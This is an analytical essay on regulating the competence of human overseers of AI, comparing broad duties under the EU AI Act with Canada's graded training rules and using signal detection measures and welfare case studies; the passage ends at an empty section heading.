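# Broad Duties or Specified Thresholds: How to Regulate the Competence of People Who Oversee AI

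## What overseeing AI requires and how competence can be regulated

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means putting a person, the overseer, in a position to watch what an AI system does and to correct, override or stop it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they judge it by whether harms become less likely and less severe. Overseers include a radiologist who checks an AI reading of a scan, a recruiter who reviews a machine-made shortlist, and a border officer who confirms a face match.

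Legislators increasingly want the people who oversee AI to be competent, but they differ on how precisely to define competence. The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, imposes a broad duty on organisations that use high-risk systems. They must choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and decide for themselves what is necessary. Rules for older occupations often set specified thresholds, such as a degree, a number of hours or a pass mark, which fix in advance what counts as competent. It is hard to choose between these approaches without first knowing what overseers do and how anyone could tell a good one from a bad one.

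### Three jobs under one name

Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to read claims for housing support and recommend whether to pay them. A caseworker acts as a reviewer of single outputs, who sees each recommendation next to the claimant's file and accepts or changes it. Someone in an operations team acts as the supervisor of the running system. They monitor how often it recommends refusal, whether that rate has drifted, and whether one group of claimants is faring unusually badly, and they decide whether to switch it off. A senior manager, who approved the system and sets the staffing and targets, answers for what both of them do.

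Gaube and colleagues split oversight into layers that map fairly well onto these jobs. The reviewer works in the real-time layer and the supervisor in the systemic layer. There is also a compliance layer, in which an officer enforces legal and contractual obligations. This covers only part of the senior manager's job, which includes controlling the budget and the workload. Gaube and colleagues stress that these are roles and that one person may fill several. A radiologist, for example, can correct a single report and also tell the hospital's safety officer that the same mistake keeps recurring.

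The three jobs require different knowledge. A reviewer of benefit claims has to know the benefit rules and be able to read a messy file. A supervisor needs some statistics and a working knowledge of how the system fails, but doesn't need to be able to decide claims. The senior manager needs less of both kinds of knowledge, but has to know what to ask and when the answers are bad enough to act on. If all three took the same course, at least one of them would spend most of it on material they don't need. The balance between the jobs may also be shifting. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that periodic review after the fact will become more common as AI systems act more independently, because it lets people cover far more activity than case-by-case checking.

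In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) further distinguish between human reviewers who act as a gate and those who act as a switch. A caseworker is a gate if no payment goes out until they sign, and a switch if the system pays by default but they can step in. Baum and Laux reserve the term oversight for the switch, and they add that clicking "approve" on every case without real judgement does not make anyone an overseer. Their usage is narrower than most people's, and they accept that one person can hold both positions. The two positions still require different competence, since a person at a gate has to stay alert through hundreds of routine files, while a person at a switch has to notice trouble when nothing prompts them to look. Baum and Laux also see a drawback in combining them, because people who help to run a process know it better but find it harder to stand back from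 it. They suggest placing an independent person higher up to compensate for this.

### What a competent person still needs

Competence, in the ordinary sense, is knowing enough to tell a good output from a bad one and knowing what to do about the bad one. It is only part of what makes oversight work. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions:

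- causal power, meaning that the overseer can actually change the outcome (a stop button with no wire behind it fails this)
- epistemic access, meaning that the overseer knows enough about the risk and the remedy
- self-control, which includes being able to keep paying attention, and which a job of watching an uneventful fleet of driverless cars may make impossible
- fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer wants to reduce the risk

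Training mainly improves epistemic access. It does not increase causal power, and it cannot improve access if the relevant information never reaches the overseer's screen. Gaube and colleagues draw similar distinctions in more practical terms. They ask whether the right information is available, whether the overseer can notice and interpret it, whether the overseer has the authority and skill to act, and whether acting is feasible given the time and cost.

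*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, describes two welfare cases that show what happens when these other things are missing. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Client advisers could formally change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but management targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many employees passed them without proper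 review.

These short accounts don't isolate a single cause. Poor training was among the faults in Poland, so better training might have helped the advisers somewhat. But it would not have cut their caseloads or reversed a manager's order. So a failure of oversight is weak evidence that the overseer was incompetent, and an organisation can satisfy a rule that covers only competence while its overseers remain powerless. Gaube and colleagues warn of a worse result, in which the overseer becomes the scapegoat for a failure that began with the designers or the employer.

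### How precise, and about what

People who argue over competence rules tend to conflate how precisely to word a requirement with what the requirement should be about. It can be about a person's credentials, their training, their performance on a test of the actual task, or the harm that people eventually suffer.

*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) uses an example from the railways to show that rules about results can be loose or tight. A loose rule could say that plants beside the track must not "become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", while a tight one could say that they must stay at least three feet from the rails. Both rules let the railway choose how to control the plants. Breedon, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG, draws a related distinction between principles-based regulation, which uses broad words such as fairness and integrity, and outcome-based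 regulation, which may set a technical result and leave the method open.

Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter from an American report on safety rules in hazardous industries, notes that some professionals call a rule "performance-based" when it requires a firm to run a management programme, even though such a rule prescribes what the firm must do. The chapter classifies rules by whether they require an action or a result, and by whether they target one contributor to a problem or the whole problem. A rule is management-based if it requires an organisation to run a system for producing competence but does not specify the system's content. This type of rule should have its own row beside the four objects already named.

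The table applies the two choices to one role, the caseworker who reviews AI recommendations on benefit claims. The wording and numbers are invented for illustration.

| What the rule is about | Broad wording | Precise wording |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The agency shall use only suitably qualified reviewers. | Every reviewer shall hold a diploma in benefits law and a current certificate in AI-assisted decisions. |
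| Training | The agency shall train reviewers adequately in the system's limits. | Every reviewer shall complete 20 hours of training before starting and 4 hours a year after that. |
| Measured performance | Reviewers shall be able to detect wrong recommendations reliably. | On 200 past claims, 40 of them with a known wrong recommendation, every reviewer shall override at least 28 of the wrong ones and at most 40 of the 160 right ones. |
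| Final harm | The agency shall protect claimants from harm caused by wrong recommendations. | In each quarterly audit, at most 3% of reviewed decisions shall be wrong. |
| The organisation's system | The agency shall run an effective system for selecting, training and checking reviewers. | The agency shall keep a written competence plan, compare it with override records every six months and send the results to the regulator. |

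The test on 200 claims is as prescriptive as the 20-hour course. It gives the agency no more say in what counts as competent, though it lets the agency decide how reviewers reach that standard. Disliking rules about hours and diplomas is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer a broad duty, because someone who dislikes them may only want equally precise rules about something closer to the reviewers' work.

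Broad duties also differ in how much of a problem they cover. American workplace law contains a general duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards, which the National Academies class as a rule about the whole problem. A duty to appoint competent overseers sounds just as general but covers only one contributor to harm, the overseer. An agency could comply with it fully while claimants kept losing money because the AI system was poor. A phrase like "necessary competence" also does not specify which row of the table it belongs to, so the agency decides, and it may choose the row that is easiest to document.

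The same issue arises in checking compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with experiments in which overseers monitor a system and investigators see whether they catch its errors. One sample checklist item is that the overseer has been told about the human tendency to trust AI too much. An auditor can tick that item in a minute, but finding out whether the overseer then trusts the AI any less takes time, money and people who know how to run a study.

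### Measuring whether a reviewer catches errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Suppose the AI recommends refusing a claim because the claimant earns too much, but the payslips in the file show a lower income. A caseworker with automation bias accepts the recommendation, perhaps without opening the payslips. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine the legal consequences of the Act's explicit reference to this psychological concept. EDPS adds that the bias can persist even among operators who are free to object, because they may feel less qualified than the machine when the data are complex. Experiments have found the bias in both experienced professionals and novices.

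Some reviewers make the opposite mistake, trusting the system too little and overturning correct outputs. A useful measure has to count both mistakes. Psychologists already have one from signal detection theory, which studies how people distinguish real signals from misleading noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to overseers. It separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error given the same apparent evidence.

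The idea runs roughly like this. Every case gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, stronger or weaker. Wrong outputs give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, so no reviewer gets everything right. The reviewer overrides whenever the impression passes some personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression from wrong outputs and the average from right ones, in units of their spread. Under the usual assumption that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, two observable rates are enough to calculate it:

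d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A hit is overriding a wrong output, and a false alarm is overriding a correct one. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. A reviewer who overrides at random has a d′ of 0.

Now give two reviewers the same 1,000 claims, in 50 of which the AI's recommendation is wrong.

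| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden (of 50) | 40 | 5 |
| Right outputs overridden (of 950) | 190 | 19 |
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| d′ | 0.84 − (−0.84) ≈ 1.68 | −1.28 − (−2.05) ≈ 0.77 |

A is much better at judging which recommendations are wrong, yet A and B could have taken the same 20-hour course and hold the same certificate. At these rates, we would expect A to pass the 200-claim test with about 32 hits and 32 false alarms, and B to fail it with about 4 hits.

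Ranking them by simple accuracy would reverse the order, because B ends with 936 correct decisions and A with 800. A reviewer who accepted every recommendation without reading it would get 950 right.

The formula also separates skill from caution. If A became as reluctant to override as B, with a false-alarm rate of 2%, A would still catch about 18 of the 50 errors to B's 5. If a trainer made B suspicious enough to override correct outputs as often as A does, B would catch about 24 errors instead of 5. That gain could be mistaken for an improvement in skill, but B's d′ would be unchanged, and B would still catch 16 fewer errors than A. Warnings about automation bias may well work this way, shifting the cut-off without improving the person's ability to see errors.

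Values of d′ measured in real reviewing tasks are similar. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces, most of them of different people whom a commercial algorithm would have matched by mistake. (They count recognising a true match as the hit, but swapping the labels leaves d′ unchanged.) d′ was 1.81 for mistakes the algorithm makes at looser security settings and 1.24 for those it still makes at stricter settings. Stricter settings produce fewer mistakes, but those that remain are harder for people to detect.

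Even on the hard pairs, the volunteers caught about four in five false matches, but they also rejected a third of the true matches. At that rate, a reviewer of the 1,000 claims would overturn more than 300 good recommendations. The real figure could be lower, because nine of every twelve pairs in the experiment were of different people, which may have nudged volunteers towards saying "different". On the other hand, the volunteers never saw the algorithm's verdict, so automation bias could not affect their answers. On the hard pairs, d′ ranged from 1.06 to 1.44 across four algorithms of similar accuracy. This is the most awkward result for certificates, because a score of this kind describes a person working with a particular system and may not carry over when the employer buys another one.

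Using d′ also requires knowing which outputs were wrong. This is easy enough to determine for a miscalculated income. Langer and colleagues argue that the method extends to unfair outputs, but only once someone has chosen a standard of fairness, and people disagree about which to choose.

### What each mistake costs

Whether a reviewer is worth having depends on how many good recommendations they overturn as well as on their sensitivity. After A's review, 200 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong, including 10 errors A missed and 190 good recommendations A overturned. After B's review, 64 are wrong. With no reviewer, 50 would be wrong. If every wrong decision did equal damage, the office should use neither reviewer.

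A missed error and a wrong override rarely do equal damage. A missed error may leave a family without rent money. A wrong override may do the same to another family, or it may only send a sound claim to a colleague for a second look. If a missed error does k times as much damage as a wrong override, having no reviewer does the least damage when k is below 3.8, B is the best choice between 3.8 and about 4.9, and A is best above that.

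Reviewers also matter when the roles are reversed and the AI looks for human mistakes that people then correct. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the American food-benefit programme. It first assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect and that staff correct 80% of the real errors it flags. Cutting the AI's rate to 60% left 17 jurisdictions reaching the target with AI-only review, and 25 with ordinary review alongside it. Cutting the human rate to 60% instead left 17 and 24. Weak reviewers therefore did about as much harm as a weak detector, though both rates are assumptions that nobody measured in real staff. In this model, a detector that finds more errors also produces more false flags, each of which someone has to read.

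A regulator who sets the pass mark for a performance test decides, openly or not, how to weigh missed errors against overrides of correct recommendations. A test that counted only errors caught would give full marks to a reviewer who overrode every recommendation.

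## What current rules ask of people who oversee automated systems

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act governs whom an organisation may appoint to oversee a high-risk system, Article 14 governs what the developer must enable those people to do, and Article 4 covers AI knowledge among staff in general. The Act sets no pass mark, course length or qualification for overseers. Canada's federal government is more specific with its own departments, tying the training they must give to the risk of the system.

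### Appointing people with the "necessary competence"

In the text that the European Commission reproduces, Article 26(2) requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A ban on overrides like the one that some managers in Poland's employment service imposed would probably breach the authority requirement, and an impossible caseload would probably breach the support requirement.

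The article requires overseers to have the necessary training but does not require the deployer to train them, so an organisation could comply by hiring people who already know the work.

Deployers can use the measures and instructions from the provider (the developer) to work out what is necessary. Under Article 14(3), set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 26(1) requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use, while Article 26(3) lets it decide how to organise its own resources to carry out the provider's measures.

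In the welfare office example, the developer of the claims system might design a screen that shows the payslips beside each recommendation, and write in the instructions that reviewers must first practise on 20 past claims. The office would then presumably have to run the practice sessions, though it could choose the trainer and the timetable. If the developer required only "suitably trained" reviewers, the office would again have to judge for itself what training was suitable. The developer's instructions can therefore set a specific threshold for caseworkers even though the Act contains none. The developer probably knows best how the system fails, but it also has a commercial reason not to demand expensive overseers.

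The Act is vaguer about the other two oversight jobs. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system and, if it may present a risk, to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The supervisor of the running system does this work, but the duty falls on the organisation, and the paragraph does not mention the supervisor's competence. Article 26(2) covers the supervisor only if monitoring counts as part of "human oversight". It does not seem to cover the senior manager who sets the budget and the targets.

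Deployers must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. If the logs record overrides, an employer could use them to see how its reviewers behave, but Article 26 does not require this.

### Five abilities the system must support

Article 14(4) is the nearest thing in the Act to a description of a competent overseer, although the duty concerns how the provider supplies the system. The provider must deliver it in such a way that overseers are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things:

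- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system advises people who take decisions
- interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools exist
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or halt it safely, through a stop button or something similar

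Most of this list fits the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out. Understanding the system and interpreting its output are forms of what they call epistemic access, and the powers to override and stop the system are forms of causal power. Awareness of automation bias has some bearing on self-control, another of their conditions. The list leaves out fitting intentions, which means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A developer could do little about those intentions because the employer sets the overseer's targets, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

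The abilities also differ greatly in how easy they are to check. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but finding out whether caseworkers "correctly interpret" a recommendation takes an experiment. Article 14 implies a standard with words such as "properly" and "correctly", but it does not define that standard, prescribe an experiment or set a required score.

The provision on automation bias is even harder to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier examine this difficulty and how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the bias between providers and deployers. They conclude that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. For example, a provider might print a warning above every recommendation, but that would do little to help a caseworker who has 90 files to clear by Friday, and the deployer sets the caseload.

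### Two people for each match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, such as by matching faces in camera footage to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This minimum of two is the only number in Article 14's requirements for overseers. Both people need the same "necessary competence, training and authority" as any other overseer, but the Act does not specify what level of competence is necessary.

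A rough calculation suggests what the second person adds. In the face-matching experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained volunteers accepted about a fifth of the hard false matches and rejected about a third of the true ones. Suppose two such people judge each match independently, and both have to confirm it.

| | One reviewer | Two independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| False matches confirmed | 20% | 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% |
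| True matches confirmed | 2/3 ≈ 67% | 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 44% |

Part of the change comes from extra caution, since the pair confirms fewer matches, both true and false. But the pair is also better at telling true matches from false ones, with a d′ of about 1.6 when treated as a single reviewer, against about 1.3 for either person alone. The second check greatly helps people whom the system has wrongly matched, but the operator loses more than half of its correct identifications. Trained staff would presumably do better than these volunteers.

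The assumption that the two reviewers' errors are independent is weak. Some lookalikes fool nearly everyone, and two colleagues who took the same course may have learned to miss the same things. If their mistakes overlapped completely, the second reviewer would catch nothing the first had missed. Requiring them to work "separately" should stop one from copying the other, but it doesn't make their errors unrelated.

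The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers two checks disproportionate. In such cases, a border officer may confirm a face match alone, though a wrong match can do a great deal of harm.

### No enforcement record yet

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026 or August 2027. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to simplify the Act, would have tied the start to the availability of technical standards and guidance, which were running late. The final amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, set fixed delays instead, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

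According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, human oversight becomes mandatory on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, which include remote biometric identification. It becomes mandatory on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that are already covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I.

The duty in Article 26(2) to use overseers with the "necessary competence" has not yet started, so no authority has enforced it and deployers have no past decisions to consult. Claims that this broad EU duty works or fails are therefore still predictions. Official guidance may narrow the meaning of "necessary competence" before the duty starts. When the European Commission made its proposal, it was preparing guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers.

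### From ensuring literacy to supporting it

Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies. It covers AI systems of every risk level and everyone who operates or uses them on an organisation's behalf, including contractors. Until December 2027, it is the only one of the three articles that binds an overseer's employer.

AI literacy is a looser idea than competence to oversee. The Act defines literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. A caseworker could meet that definition and still be poor at spotting a wrong income figure in a messy file.

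The 2026 amendment weakened the duty. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints both versions. Providers and deployers formerly had to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". They must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", and a new sentence adds that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". They must still consider their staff's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context in which the staff will use the system, and the people on whom they will use it.

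The European Commission had proposed going much further, by lifting the duty from companies and requiring the Commission and the member states to encourage literacy instead, through training opportunities, information and other non-binding measures. It argued that the duty was ineffective because a single solution did not suit every kind of organisation, and that it burdened smaller firms in particular. The recital refers to data on that burden but gives no figures. The Commission did not carry out a formal impact assessment because it regarded the amendments as technical. It stressed that training obligations for deployers of high-risk systems would remain.

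The one-size-fits-all complaint is a little odd, because Article 4 did not prescribe a course, such as a compulsory 20 hours of training, and required organisations to take account of their own staff and circumstances. Elsewhere in the same document the Commission called the obligation "unspecified", which is probably a fairer criticism. A small firm that does not know what "sufficient" means may buy more training than it needs, or do nothing.

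In May 2026, the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a compromise. Companies kept the weaker form of their duty, and the Commission and the member states took on a duty to help them comply. A&O Shearman describes the result as an "obligation of means", a legal term for a duty to make an effort rather than to achieve a result.

The old wording was already partly a duty of effort, because of the phrase "to their best extent", but it directed that effort at a target of sufficient literacy. Suppose the welfare office gives its caseworkers a half-day course, then learns from a quiz that most of them still wrongly believe the AI reads the payslips. Under the old Article 4, the quiz would have been evidence that literacy was not yet sufficient, and the office would have had to do more if it could. Under the new one, the office can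 reply that the course supported the development of literacy and that the law requires no particular level. The quiz has therefore lost most of its legal weight, and the office has less reason to set one.

There are limits to how little an organisation can do. The measures still have to take account of the context, so a generic video about chatbots would be hard to defend for people who review benefit claims. The new sentence also refers to "any individual", which leaves room to argue that measures from which nobody learned anything did not support literacy at all. Some kind of benchmark may return in a weaker form, because the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must adopt recommendations that include common objectives. These recommendations are meant to support the Commission and the member states, and they set no minimum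 for employers.

Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) says in *AI literacy*, its guidance on the new text, that organisations do not need a standardised course, an external certificate or an AI officer, and should not expect regular advance checks by the authorities. It suggests starting with the basics of data and AI, then covering the technical and legal aspects of the organisation's own systems, and then training people for particular roles. It also recommends regularly evaluating whether the measures have met their objectives.

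The agency's advice on records is more concrete. It tells organisations to record each measure's type, content, duration and participants, so that they can prove compliance at any time. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if harm results. The page does not specify how much a German employer's staff should know.

### Canada's training grades

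Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use automated systems to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people. A department first answers a questionnaire, which places the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines several of the safeguards, such as how much a human must be involved in decisions.

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* places a broad duty on departments to give employees "adequate" training in the system's design, function and implementation, so that they can "review, explain and oversee its operations". An appendix then sets training requirements according to the system's impact level. In November 2024 the Government of Canada circulated a draft revision, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which would have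 changed how the requirements varied by level.

| Impact level | Training in the 2023 version | Training in the November 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | None | Role-based training in how to use the system and explain it at a high level |
| II (moderate) | Documentation on the system's design and functionality | As for level I |
| III (high) | Documentation, and completed training courses | Role-based training that includes the system's technical aspects, repeated over time |
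| IV (very high) | Documentation, recurring courses, and a means to verify completion | As for level III |

*Policy Summer Reading List*, from the advertising trade body IAB Canada, reported that the Secretariat later updated the directive, so the rule in force may differ from both columns. The columns are still useful as two attempts to solve the same problem.

The 2023 version lies between a broad duty and a specified threshold. A department could tell whether it had to run a course and whether it had to repeat it, which is more than any EU deployer can learn from Article 26(2). But the version did not specify how long the course should last, what it should contain, or how well anyone had to do. Even at level IV, where decisions may have irreversible effects, the department had only to verify that staff had completed the training, so a reviewer who learned nothing from it could still meet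 the requirement.

The draft extended training to the lowest-risk systems and to every employee who develops, uses, manages or makes decisions relating to a system. It also tied training to the role, so reviewers, supervisors and managers would not all have taken the same course. But it reduced four grades to two and dropped the requirement to verify completion, which would have made it harder to enforce.

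Both versions required the most training at the levels where the human has the most to do. At levels III and IV a human must make the final decision, which makes them a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. At levels I and II the system may decide without direct human involvement. The draft added that people at those levels should take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system, which is closer to the position of a switch. General training in how to use and explain the system seems inadequate preparation for noticing problems without being prompted. The designers of the levels presumably accepted this because the decisions matter less and are easier to reverse.

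The Government of Canada draft would also have required departments to document client complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and to use the findings to correct problems. This addition may be more relevant to competence than the training grades, because records of complaints and overrides would give a department some data for measuring performance, which a list of completed courses does not. Override records show how often reviewers disagree with the system, but not whether they were right. Complaints can fill part of that gap, since a justified complaint can reveal an error that a reviewer let through.

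The Assistant Deputy Minister in charge of the programme, or another official whom the department's head names, is responsible for the training. The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime takes this idea of individual responsibility much further in finance.

### How a score sets the training

A graded rule depends on putting each system in the right grade. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, assigns grades using 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. A final score of up to 25% puts the system at level I, up to 50% at level II, up to 75% at level III, and anything higher at level IV.

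A benefits system that scores 90 of 169 risk points, or 53%, is at level III. If the department also scores 62 of the 77 mitigation points, a 15% deduction lowers the risk score to 76.5, or 45%, which puts the system at level II. Under the 2023 grades, staff would then no longer have to complete a course and would need only documentation. A human would also no longer have to make the final decision.

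Whether that is sensible depends on how a department earned its mitigation points. The tool groups the mitigation questions under the headings of consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. These are worthwhile, and better data should leave reviewers fewer errors to catch. But none of the headings concerns reviewers' skill, even if individual questions touch on it. A department could reduce the training it must give its overseers by doing well on privacy and consultation.

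Another weakness in the instructions is that the less a department knows about its system, the lower the impact level may be. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when the answer to a question is unknown. This is prudent for mitigation questions, because an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but it can understate the risk when applied to risk questions. Departments must complete the assessment again before the system goes live, when they should know more, and publish the final results. They must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes.

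## The case for broad duties

Canada's questionnaire can reduce the training required of reviewers because their department consulted well and protected privacy. Supporters of broad duties would expect similar results from any rule that fixes its criteria in advance, because its writers must choose a proxy for competence before seeing any reviewers. They would rather require the organisation to appoint competent people and let it judge who is competent.

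### Whom a degree requirement gets wrong

Lawyers call this the problem of over- and under-inclusion. A rule is over-inclusive if it covers people its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive if it misses people it should cover. *Problems with Rules* (Sunstein, 1995) examines the difficulties that arise when rules decide cases without close attention to the details of each case.

Of the two reviewers of benefit claims discussed earlier, A caught most of the AI's errors and B caught few. Suppose A left school at 18 and learned the benefit rules on the job, while B has a law degree. If the law requires every reviewer to hold a degree, the office must turn A away but may hire B. This ban on non-graduates is over-inclusive because it covers A, and under-inclusive because it doesn't cover B.

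Raising the requirement does not solve this. Imagine 100 applicants, 50 of whom could do the job well. The numbers are invented.

| | Degree required | Master's degree required |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled applicants admitted | 30 | 8 |
| Unskilled applicants admitted | 20 | 3 |
| Skilled applicants excluded | 20 | 42 |
| Unskilled applicants excluded | 30 | 47 |

The stricter rule keeps out most of the unskilled applicants but also most of the skilled ones, and the total number of mistakes rises from 40 to 45.

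The drafter could instead add exceptions, such as five years' experience or an equivalent foreign qualification. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, a study centred on UK financial regulation, illustrates the problem with a share-dealing example. A simple rule might require a firm to execute every order of under 10,000 securities within one business day. That is easy to apply, but some customers would do better if the firm took longer, and the firm can evade the rule by bundling small orders together. A longer rule with definitions and exceptions may fit the purpose more closely, but it will still have gaps. Black argues that, past a certain point, extra precision makes a rule less certain. A principle that firms must treat customers fairly states the purpose directly and is harder to evade.

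Sunstein's article deals with the dilemmas of both "rules and rulelessness," so he is not simply against rules. He suggests, among other things, letting officials and citizens soften a rule's hard edges. A regulator could therefore keep the degree requirement and grant A an exemption. But that would do nothing about B, who already meets the requirement and has no reason to ask for an exemption.

A broad duty does not guarantee the right choice either, since an employer impressed by law degrees could still pick B. The argument for leaving the choice to employers is that they are better placed to see the difference.

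### The employer is closer to the work

The welfare office can find out which of its reviewers catch errors. It also knows which AI system it bought, how messy the files are and how many claims each reviewer handles in a day. A legislator knows little of this and has to write rules that also cover radiologists, recruiters and border officers. A single threshold that suited all of them would have to be very low.

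Regulators could set a separate threshold for each job, but they would have to keep revising the thresholds because skill at checking one system may not carry over to the next. An office that changes supplier can retrain its reviewers before the new system goes live, while a regulator would have to learn of the change before it could revise the threshold. Breedon argues more generally that principles suit fields where regulators understand the harm they want to prevent but know less about how the industry works day to day.

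An employer's knowledge of its staff doesn't help if the employer wants something from them other than what the regulator wants. Managers in Australia's Robodebt scheme were close to the work, but they rewarded staff for the number of debt notices issued. Black concedes that any regime relying on firms' internal systems has this problem. Firms design those systems to serve their own ends, usually profit, and regulation is needed because those ends don't always match the regulator's.

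### Why the FCA refuses to write AI rules

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of financial firms, has repeatedly declined to write rules specifically for AI. The FCA says on its page about its approach that it wants firms to have the flexibility to adapt to changes in technology and markets, and that its existing frameworks mitigate many of the risks. It also believes this approach is the best way to support the UK's growth and competitiveness when the technology is moving so fast.

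In December 2025 the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, justified the policy by saying that AI changes "every three to six months", according to the law firm BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025). Rathi (2026) went further in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, a speech to the technology industry, saying that legislation "will never keep up". He pointed out that "buy now pay later" credit took about six years to come within the FCA's remit, and that the FCA had intervened before then. He also told his audience that they were best placed to understand many of the obstacles to using AI at larger scale, such as poor access to data.

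The argument from speed is strong against a rule that names a type of model or prescribes a course on one product, but weaker against a rule about skills that change slowly. A new model every few months does not change how to read a payslip, though it may change which payslips the system misreads. Rathi himself accepted that some areas will still need detailed rules.

The arguments from growth and competitiveness concern what regulation costs firms and how attractive Britain is to them, not whether a broad duty produces better overseers. They also predate the debate over regulating AI. In 2008, Black described principles-based regulation as "a weapon in the fierce battle for business between London and New York".

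The FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), gave reasons in 2007 that bear more directly on competence. It argued that detailed rules had failed to prevent misconduct such as the misselling of financial products, and that large numbers of them drew attention to the letter of the law and away from its spirit. It also thought principles would last longer in a changing market and be easier for senior managers and small firms to understand.

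### A purpose that a certificate cannot satisfy

Suppose every caseworker in the welfare office holds the required certificate, but they have accepted all of the last 5,000 recommendations, including many that the payslips plainly contradict. The office has complied with a law that requires only the certificate. If the law instead requires competent reviewers, the certificates are evidence of competence but don't settle the question. An authority could treat the record of acceptances as evidence of incompetence and act on it, even though no legislator had foreseen the problem.

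Black's main example of this advantage is the FSA's case against Citigroup. Five traders in the bank's London office developed a program that placed sell orders for government bonds on several European markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of bonds within seconds and bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices, which disrupted several markets for days. No detailed rule prohibited the strategy, because nobody had imagined it. The FSA relied only on two principles, which required the bank to act with due care and to have adequate risk management. It fined Citigroup £4 million and made the bank give up £9.96 million in profits.

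The case shows that a regulator can enforce a broad duty, but the conditions were favourable. The FSA had extensive powers, and the courts played little part in its enforcement. Black warns that many other UK regulators had to prosecute in court to obtain a formal sanction. The harm was also sudden and enormous. A reviewer who misses one more error a week than a better colleague would leave much less evidence, and the authority could not find it without first knowing which recommendations were wrong.

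### When broad duties work

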